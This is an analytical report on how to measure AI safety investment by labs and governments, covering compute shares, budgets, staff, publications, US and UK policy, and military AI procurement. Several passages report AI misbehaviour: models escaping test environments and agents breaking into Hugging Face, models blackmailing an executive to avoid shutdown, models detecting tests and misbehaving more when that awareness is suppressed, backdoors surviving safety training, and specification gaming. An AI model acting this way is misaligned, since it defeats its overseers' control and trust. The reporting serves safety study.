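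Outsiders can verify how much compute a company uses much more easily than what it uses the compute for. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of total compute, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. But an auditor who confirmed that a thousand chips ran for a week would still have to take the company's word that they were running safety research. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor measures like these from inside the company.

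Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe what a proper count would involve. A company would log every job on its chips, with the person who owned it, the chips and hours it took, and the code and data it ran on. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capability work. An outside auditor would then check the disclosure. (The percentages in their sample disclosure are invented, so nobody should quote them as data.)

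Dean and Larsen's definition of safety research is stricter than Anthropic's. They count work as capability research if it helps capability at all, even when it also helps safety. A project that is mostly about safety but makes models somewhat better would presumably count toward Anthropic's 6%, but Dean and Larsen would exclude it. Anthropic's safety share would be lower under their definition, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

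The definition matters more once someone acts on the number. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies rename projects to escape a limit. They note that a simple rule, counting everything an AI company does as capability work, would meet all their requirements. They propose a narrower definition so that companies can still put compute into safety, and they accept that its boundaries will be fuzzy. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of total compute, the error would be bigger than Anthropic's entire safety share.

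Finally, a company that publishes a low figure may look worse than one that publishes nothing. Gan collects outside estimates of the share of compute spending that companies put into R&D: about three-quarters at OpenAI in 2024 and half in 2025, and about 60% at Anthropic in 2025. Those estimates include some safety work but don't show how much, so the 6% is not evidence that Anthropic spends less on safety than its rivals do.

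### Money

A figure in dollars would include salaries and be easier to compare with a government's budget. Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts, so Anthropic's plan to sell shares publicly raised hopes of getting such a figure.

In September 2026, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic did not say in the draft how much it had spent on safety research. It did tell investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

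Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October, and it probably has no safety total either. In a passage that Gan quotes, the company says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it has no ready-made safety figure to report. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used the filing to work out how Anthropic divides its compute, but took the safety share from the September estimate. Some numbers may still be added. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found several financial figures left blank and expects an amended version.

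The prospectus does give the total compute and infrastructure spending that safety draws on. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Its revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion. Gan calculates from the accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute spending, which leaves at least 73% for research, model development, the company's internal use and people who use Claude for free.

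### A worked estimate

Multiplying the three numbers gives a rough dollar figure for safety compute in the first half of 2026:

$8.95 billion × 73% × 6% = $0.39 billion.

That is about 39 times what Congress allotted to CAISI, the American government's testing unit, for all of fiscal 2026. It is also less than a twentieth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in those six months.

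The estimate depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that all of the 73% is research. Anthropic measured the 6% against R&D compute, but Gan's 73% also includes free users and internal use, so the calculation applies the 6% to too large a base. The estimate could also be too low, because 73% is a minimum and customers may have used less than the remaining 27%.

The dates don't match either, because the sample week was in July, after the half-year had ended. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $5.56 billion in the second, so safety's share in January could have been quite different from its share in July.

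The estimate also assumes that 6% of compute accounts for 6% of the compute bill. An hour on an old chip is cheaper than an hour on a new one, so if safety researchers get the older machines, their share of the bill is smaller than their share of the hours. Idle capacity also costs money but belongs to no category.

| Change to the estimate | Safety compute, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | $0.39bn |
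| Research takes 60% of compute spending, the outside estimate for 2025 | $0.32bn |
| Research takes 50% | $0.27bn |
| Safety takes 12% of all research compute, as it did of AI-run research | $0.78bn |
| Only half of the safety work is alignment | $0.20bn |
| Research takes 50%, and a third of the safety work is alignment | $0.09bn |

The alignment fractions in the last two rows are guesses. Without those rows, the estimates run from about $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion, and the top of that range depends on a 12% share known only for AI-run research. In every row, safety gets a small part of the research compute. The alignment figure is much less certain, and the estimates support nothing more precise than "probably a few hundred million dollars in six months, possibly less than a hundred million."

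None of this includes wages. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The remaining 42% or so includes an unspecified amount for safety researchers' pay.

### Staff

Counting people captures some of the effort that measuring compute misses, because a researcher who needs few chips still counts as one researcher. Outsiders can also attempt this count for companies that disclose nothing, by searching job titles, team pages and the names on papers.

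In March, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and wrote that investment in safety jobs looked like a rounding error beside the money for more powerful systems. An airliner on that route carries a few hundred passengers. thezvi gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. If the flight carried 300 people and they all worked at Anthropic, they would make up less than 6% of its staff. They work at several companies, so Anthropic's share must be lower, unless Olson's estimate is too low.

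A count of safety staff based on job titles may well be too small, because titles are a poor guide to what people work on. An engineer who spends half the week building tests for dangerous behaviour and the other half improving the product has one title. Companies also differ in whether they call security staff, content moderators and policy lawyers "safety". A narrow definition misses people who do alignment work inside ordinary training teams, while a broad one includes many people who have never worked on alignment.

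Headcounts can also change quickly. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported on 31 August that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work after its models broke out of badly configured tests. That is nearly 3% of the September headcount. The move is decent evidence of priorities because the company gave up product work for it, a safety tax that outsiders can see. It is not evidence of more alignment research. One thing Anthropic built in response was a containment measure, a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test, blocks the attempt and alerts a person.

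More recently, counting people has become less reliable because people do less of the work. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, nearly six for each employee. A safety team of fifty with thousands of agents could get through more work than a team of two hundred without them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, capital's share of AI R&D spending, meaning the share spent on things like chips instead of wages. As that share rises, staff numbers become a worse guide to where the effort goes. The paper also proposes collecting data on whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research, which headcounts can't show.

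### Publications

Published research is free to read and goes back years, so it is the easiest of the four to count and the only one that shows a trend. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts begin in 2016, the Anthropic posts in 2021 and the DeepMind entries in 2023, and all three sets run to 2025.

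Finke gave each title to a Gemini model, which assigned a probability to each of three topics: safety, capabilities and other. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how likely a new publication was to be about safety on any given date.

Finke found that safety's share of output was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind, while Anthropic's was falling in a trend Finke calls "very robust." These counts didn't match the ranking Finke began with, in which Anthropic is first and OpenAI and DeepMind are tied behind it. Many people concerned about AI safety take that ranking for granted. Finke suggests that someone judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI as equals. Finke also says that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, so the order of the companies is less certain than Anthropic's decline.

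I would not put much weight on the direction either, and neither would some commenters on the cross-posted version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes a lot of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. If Anthropic moved more of that work there over the years, safety's share of the main blog would fall even if the company did more alignment research. Finke agreed to add the missing posts in a second version. He had already offered another innocent explanation, that Anthropic's product teams may have started to write more.

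Another commenter raised a problem that more searching can't fix. Companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models, because rivals would use it, but they publish plenty of safety work. Suppose a company finishes 6 safety projects and 94 capability projects in a year, and publishes all 6 safety projects but only 9 of the capability projects. Safety is then 40% of its published work but 6% of its total work. A company could double its published safety share just by becoming more secretive about its capability research. DeepMind's figure is also distorted in the opposite direction, because DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look smaller.

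Titles are also a weak basis for classification, and the count treats a short post the same as a year-long project. Finke seems right to describe the result as an accurate measurement of something that may have little to do with what people care about. The trend can't replace several years of compute figures from Anthropic, but it is a reason to ask for them.

### What the Future of Life Institute grades

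Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better source. The index, which the non-profit publishes twice a year, grades companies' practices, though people often cite it as if it measured effort.

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and grouped it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Five companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts chose their own weights and graded each domain from A to F against absolute standards. The institute then averaged their grades.

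| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

None of the 37 indicators measures the share of a company's resources that goes to safety. Technical safety research is one indicator in the existential safety domain, alongside the company's strategy, its internal monitoring and its support for outside researchers. Other domains include indicators such as watermarks, user privacy and whistleblower protection. These are worth grading, but a company could improve on most of them with good lawyers and a modest budget. It could also double its spending on alignment without changing its overall grade much.

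The existential safety column is the closest to alignment, and Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade in it. This fits Finke's guess that the two companies are closer to each other than their reputations suggest, though letter grades are coarse and these average the subjective judgements of seven people. A reader who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI might give existential safety less weight than the panel did. The grades use evidence from before July, so they don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in or Anthropic's compute estimate.

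### Two yardsticks

A share of 6% looks small, but it needs something to stand beside. Two public figures are available, and Gan cites both.

In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Anthropic made no such promise, but the pledge shows how much one leading company was once willing to announce. If the 6% applies to 73% of Anthropic's compute spending, safety gets about 4.4% of the total, less than a quarter of the 20% OpenAI announced.

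The words "to date" make the pledge smaller than it sounds, because they fixed the amount of compute in 2023 and companies have kept buying more. Suppose OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for the whole period, and its total compute had doubled every year. The alignment share would have been 10% after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still ended up giving alignment a smaller share than Anthropic gives to safety now. OpenAI disbanded the team it had created for this work in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year pledge. That doesn't prove that the compute never reached alignment researchers elsewhere in the company. Checking would require the kind of log that Dean and Larsen describe.

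The second yardstick comes from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that at least one-third of the budget for AI R&D should go to safety and ethical use. This target should be easier to reach than a third of compute, because budgets include salaries and "ethical use" covers more than safety work.

Safety is unlikely to make up a third of Anthropic's R&D spending, even when costs other than compute are included. If the R&D budget divides in the same proportion as the company's operating expenses did in 2025, with 58% going to compute and 42% to everything else, and safety gets 6% of the compute, then about 71% of the other R&D money would have to go to safety for the total to reach a third. Compute probably takes up a larger share of the R&D budget than of the company's expenses, which would make the required share higher. Anthropic would have to employ more people to make its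 models safe than to make them better, and there is no sign of that in anyone's headcount.

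## How to read governments' strategies and institutions

Budgets record what a government has agreed to pay for. Strategies and institutions give earlier evidence, since officials often write a plan or change an agency's duties before they ask for the money. They are also easier to misread, because a government can announce an aim without funding it.

### Coding the US AI Action Plan

Coding a strategy means splitting it into separate commitments, assigning each one to a group from the sorting rule, and recording who has to carry it out, its deadline and its funding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps a tracker of this kind for the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

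The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* begins: "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The full text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, has 103 recommended actions under 30 headings. Sorting them one by one gives this result:

| Group | Actions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic control | 22 | Rivals and allies, including export controls (12); military and intelligence use (7); the political content of AI (3) |
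| Supply and uptake at home | 54 | Deregulation, electricity, data centres, chips, datasets, training for workers, use by civilian agencies |
| Technical alignment | 3 | Interpretability, control and robustness |
| Other safety work | 22 | Evaluations, cybersecurity, incident response, biosecurity, deepfakes |
| Unclear | 2 | Protecting AI companies from spies and hackers; assessing rivals' AI systems |

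The 54 actions on supply and uptake don't determine who owns or directs an AI system, so the comparison excludes them, as it did civilian research grants. This strict count is 22 to 3. However, the plan presents the 54 actions as ways to win the race, so a reader who wants to classify actions by their intended purpose could add them to strategic control, which would then have 76 actions, nearly three-quarters of the total.

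Even the count of three is generous. One is an instruction to DARPA to start a programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", which mixes alignment with containment and resistance to attack. Another is a request for a future research plan to prioritise the same subjects. The third is a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems, which would normally count as other safety work under the sorting rule.

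The result depends on counting alignment separately from other safety work. Counting all safety work together would give 25 actions, three more than for strategic control, and the plan would look balanced. Two people should therefore code the list separately and compare their results before anyone quotes a ratio. They also need to read every action, because a keyword search would miscount. The plan uses the noun "alignment" for how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and for getting allies to match American export controls, but never in its technical sense.

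None of the 103 actions in Trump's AI Action Plan mentions loss of control. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, from the newsletter Transformer, quotes a critic who called this a "missed opportunity", but says the plan is better than many people had feared. The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It says this makes AI hard to use in defence and that research breakthroughs would help the United States use AI in "high-stakes national security domains", which is a self-interested reason to fund alignment.

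### From recommendation to result

The plan sets no budget or completion date for any of its actions. Some actions are worded more firmly than others, but firm wording is a poor guide to what happens. One action would "require" every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and it calls for enforcement instead of voluntary promises. A year later, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center think tank in Washington, found no new government-wide rule with such enforcement.

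According to the audit, by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed 7 of the 103 actions and partly carried out 54. Another 9 were in progress, and public records were not enough to verify the remaining 33. The Wilson Center found the record strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. The neglected actions go beyond safety. For example, the plan asks for new chip export controls, but the administration had made no major revisions to those it inherited.

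DARPA's programme exists and is called AI Forge. DARPA (2026) quotes the plan's wording in a report on research challenges, which draws on a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies. NSF, the programme's other main sponsor, says that research on AI control should lay the groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The plan doesn't mention loss of control, but officials have included it in the programme that carries the plan out. An undated AI Forge page lists 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects, so unless that has changed, the plan's main action on alignment has so far only set a research agenda and recruited institutions.

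A count of actions also has limits, however careful the coding. It gives a hackathon the same weight as a new system of export controls. It can count one action twice, because the plan repeats a sentence on national-security evaluations word for word under two headings. It also misses important things that governments do but never wrote down. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, write that the White House's approach to security weaknesses has "veered" from the plan. In June 2026, for example, eleven months into the plan, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

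Britain's plan of January 2025 has 50 actions, and its stated aims are growth, higher living standards, better public services and new British companies. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report, ministers say they have met their commitments on 38 of the actions (76%). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that they met only half of those on regulation. The 76% is not directly comparable with the 7% that the Wilson Center counts as complete in America, because the British government assessed its own progress.

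Coding only that document would also miss the Alignment Project, Britain's main alignment programme, which the AI Security Institute announced six months later. A fair comparison between countries has to cover what their institutions do as well as their headline plans.

### Renaming the safety institutes

In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The evidence that this was a retreat from alignment is weak for Britain and mixed for the United States, though many people interpreted it that way.

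Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the institute was turning from safety towards national security. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change".

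Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The funding that followed is better evidence of the government's priorities than the letter. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the new fund at over £15 million in July 2025, and by February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million could account for nearly half of the increase, so the growth is weaker evidence of the government's own commitment than it first appears.

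The fund's name is a little broader than its contents. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two questions for researchers: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Only the second is alignment under the sorting rule, and the institute doesn't say how the grants are split between the two. Still, publicly organised alignment research in Britain very probably grew after the institute dropped "safety" from its name.

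The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and lists six duties for the renamed centre. Two are plainly strategic control: assessing the international competition in AI, and guarding American companies against foreign regulation while securing "US dominance" of standards. The others mostly concern testing, security and backdoors in rivals' systems. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and none of its six duties mentions alignment.

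By October 2026 the centre had a new name. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties in almost the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The new name is therefore not a sign that the government had begun to worry about machines far more capable than people.

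Although the centre's name changed, its core function of testing models for dangerous abilities stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Such testing falls under other safety work, and there is no public figure for alignment research at the centre before or after 2025. The best sign of growth is AI Forge, in which the centre is a partner, but it has produced little so far.

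The public can see more of the centre's findings on Chinese models than on the American models it tests. In June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House about reports that it had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked why the centre no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The centre's assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, appeared after the middle of June, so the Associated Press overstates the change when it says that the centre has stopped publishing research. The three evaluations by the centre that the Wilson Center cites as evidence of progress are also all of Chinese models.

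The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he took over. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that White House officials objected to his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, with which the government was in dispute. If so, they were willing to leave the post vacant rather than keep an expert who had worked there. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation, but that does not show why he left. The director of NIST has been running the centre since.

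CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report of 12 October, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff could then soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre influence and money. It could use the money, since its allocation is about an eighth the size of its British counterpart's budget. Both effects are possible at once. One way to tell which is stronger would be to see whether the centre publishes anything unwelcome about an American model.

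### The voluntary testing scheme

American developers let the government test their models before release, though no law requires it. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it could see what the models were capable of.

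President Trump gave the arrangement a firmer basis on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It asks companies for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that the order expressly disclaims authority to create licences or permits for AI models. A company can decline to take part, and the order does not let the government hold back a model that does badly.

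Officials had finished the detailed framework by the start of August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it, and that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

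Outsiders know about the framework from press reports. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, it covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but defines neither term. It exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although officials were reportedly reconsidering that exemption within days. It also encourages companies to share a model as close to its release as possible, and once a company has shared a model, its own employees may no longer use it.

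The last rule matters most for alignment. OpenAI was testing the agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so a check just before release would have come too late. John Schulman, whom Transformer cites, thinks the rule could make things worse by giving companies a reason to use earlier and less safe versions internally.

Both sceptics and supporters of regulation have criticised the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is generally sceptical of regulation, accepts that the government may need to classify its test questions but sees no reason to hide how the programme works. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more regulation, says the rules can restrain companies only if outsiders know what they are. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) objects on commercial grounds that the big companies have read the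 rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

As far as outsiders can tell, the scheme counts as other safety work under the sorting rule. It gives officials early knowledge of what the most powerful American models can do, which is also obviously useful for strategic control. Without the framework's text, a coder can't tell how much weight it gives to safety and how much to strategic control.

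### Summit agendas

Britain held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The governments at Bletchley signed a declaration that listed unintended loss of control and failures of alignment with human intent among the risks of frontier AI. The Paris declaration was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

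The summit titles reflect a wider agenda, but they are weak evidence of what any one government wants. The host chooses the theme, and a joint text contains only what dozens of countries can accept. Britain made its largest public announcement of alignment money, the first Alignment Project grants, on the closing day of the Delhi summit, which had "Impact" in its title (release reprinted by Granted AI).

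### What legislators pay attention to

Legislators' attention can be measured in the same way as a strategy. The coder marks whether each statement on AI in a fixed set of hearings and debates raises misaligned systems, rivalry with China, both or neither. A second coder repeats the exercise. The set has to be large and chosen in advance, because members at a hearing on export controls will talk a lot about China whatever they privately think.

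The "neither" category will probably be large. The August 2026 issue of Transformer that described the testing framework reports nine items involving members of Congress. Four concern the testing, risks or regulation of advanced AI, two concern children, and one each concerns jobs, data centres and an American company's use of Chinese models. One week of one newsletter is far too small a sample to generalise from, but it suggests that a count limited to alignment and China would leave out much of what Congress does about AI.

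Attention to misaligned systems clearly rose after the July break-in, and again in September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on "rogue AI", with witnesses from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. According to a viewer whose account the blogger thezvi passed on, every senator there wanted new legislation and tougher liability for developers. The viewer said they worried about falling behind China, but thought they had to stop rogue AI even if that meant moving more slowly.

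The two subjects were also hard to separate. One senator argued that China's rulers would meet the same problems and stop, "so we're not really in a race". Another said that China "isn't concerned with human life". Both statements would go in the "both" column even though the senators drew opposite conclusions, so a good count also needs to record the conclusion.

The account comes from one delighted viewer, and the senators had met specifically to discuss rogue AI. Voters' concern was also recent. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, but still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues.

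Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, says the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the elections of November 2026. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing. Several Republican senators also want to act on AI, and he thinks the 60 votes needed to pass an AI bill in the Senate are within reach.

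President Trump is the larger obstacle. His June order says that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and CBS News reports that he called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. In September he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. These statements are more informative than most political talk because they match what he did. Even the testing scheme he approved lets companies refuse.

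Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin suggests Congress could instead put money for the testing centre into a bill the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Such funding would be better evidence of Congress's priorities than anything the senators said at the hearing.

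## How military AI tests the order of priorities

A military that buys an AI system wants it to obey orders, arrive soon and work reliably in a war. It can rarely have all three in full, so its choices show which it cares about most. The United States is the best-documented case. In 2026 its defence department told staff to adopt AI much faster, and then ended up in court against a supplier over who may limit the military's use of a model.

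### What "imperfect alignment" means

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed a six-page strategy for military AI. It was one of three coordinated memoranda from that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight. In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) tells senior officers and officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

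Hegseth, who heads the American military, doesn't define "alignment" here. If he means it in the technical sense, he has openly ranked speed above making AI behave as intended. But officials also use the word to mean agreement among offices and policies.

The memo's wording supports the bureaucratic meaning. It uses "align" in only two other places, both about policy. It says the strategy is "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan, and that existing guidance has to align with the memo. The disputed sentence is in a paragraph about adoption rates, just before an order to measure how fast projects deploy AI. The Pentagon has used the word this way before. A Department of the Air Force page on the 2023 defence AI strategy promises "stronger alignment and synchronization", which can only refer to organisations. On this reading, Hegseth was telling people not to wait until every office agreed.

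The best evidence for the technical meaning is a glossary from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which has to carry out much of the strategy. It defines alignment by whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, cites that definition and treats the sentence as being about AI models, but notes that the strategy does not define the term.

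The bureaucratic reading seems somewhat more likely, but the text is ambiguous, and the orders in the rest of the memo are better evidence. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in a statute. New models are to reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys them.

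None of the memo's orders requires anyone to check whether a model does what its operators intend. The closest is an order for benchmarks of "model objectivity", which Hegseth wants in order to exclude models with ideological "tuning". This order counts as strategic control because it governs political content. Speed therefore outranks testing in the published strategy, whichever meaning Hegseth had in mind, though the memo also has a classified annex that may contain more orders.

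### Why a faster military needs more alignment

CNAS accepts the Pentagon's urgency and argues that it makes alignment more important. Until recently, AI systems weren't capable enough for the most consequential military work. As they improve, their use becomes limited by how far commanders can trust them. A planning system is more useful if it connects to command systems, and a hacking system is more useful with access to the open internet, but granting that access is reckless unless the system reliably pursues the right goal. Generals therefore have the self-interested reason for alignment described in the first section, and so does the Chinese military, which is also trying to adopt large language models.

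Armed forces already know a lot about unreliable machines. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Engineers can trace faults in conventional software through its written rules, but they can't do that with a trained model. CNAS also separates misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but if a targeting system has learned to pursue the wrong targets, making it more capable makes it better at finding them.

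Misalignment of this kind can arise in more than one way. In "specification gaming", a system earns its reward without doing the task. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched it through a camera. The arm learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In "goal misgeneralisation", the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that happens to match it during training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right.

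Advanced language models can also deceive the people who test them. In experiments Anthropic published in June 2025, leading models in a simulated company regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. CNAS concedes that critics reasonably called the scenarios unrealistic and that models had so far behaved worse in experiments than in real use.

The findings about testing are more troubling for a military buyer. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. In another study, Anthropic trained models to act harmfully when they saw a trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. A military relying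 on an ordinary acceptance test could have approved them.

CNAS thinks the problem may be worse in war, because combat produces situations unlike the training data and enemies try to create more of them. Developers also usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work may require secrecy, deception and force. A model has to learn to deceive the enemy when a commander authorises it, without starting to deceive the commander. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from general-purpose models, and CNAS says there has been little research on whether military settings make misbehaviour more likely. Its warning that models with strong hacking skills are especially risky is better supported. Four months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

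CNAS recommends both alignment and other safety work. The alignment work includes basic research funded by grants from DARPA, the NSF and their counterpart in the intelligence agencies. The other safety work includes exercises in which people play a misaligned model, with its access to email and code, to test whether safeguards catch them. CNAS also wants realistic test environments, alignment specialists inside government, and ways to verify how a developer trained a model without exposing trade secrets. It warns that if the government rejects any model whose written reasoning reveals bad intentions, developers may train their models to hide those intentions.

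Another recommendation is to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's. Three weeks before the paper came out, the Pentagon banned one of the leading developers.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic demanded

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public record of the quarrel and sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

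In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given how serious a mistake would be. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

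Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no other vendor had raised them and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to lift its limits on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were contradictory, because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

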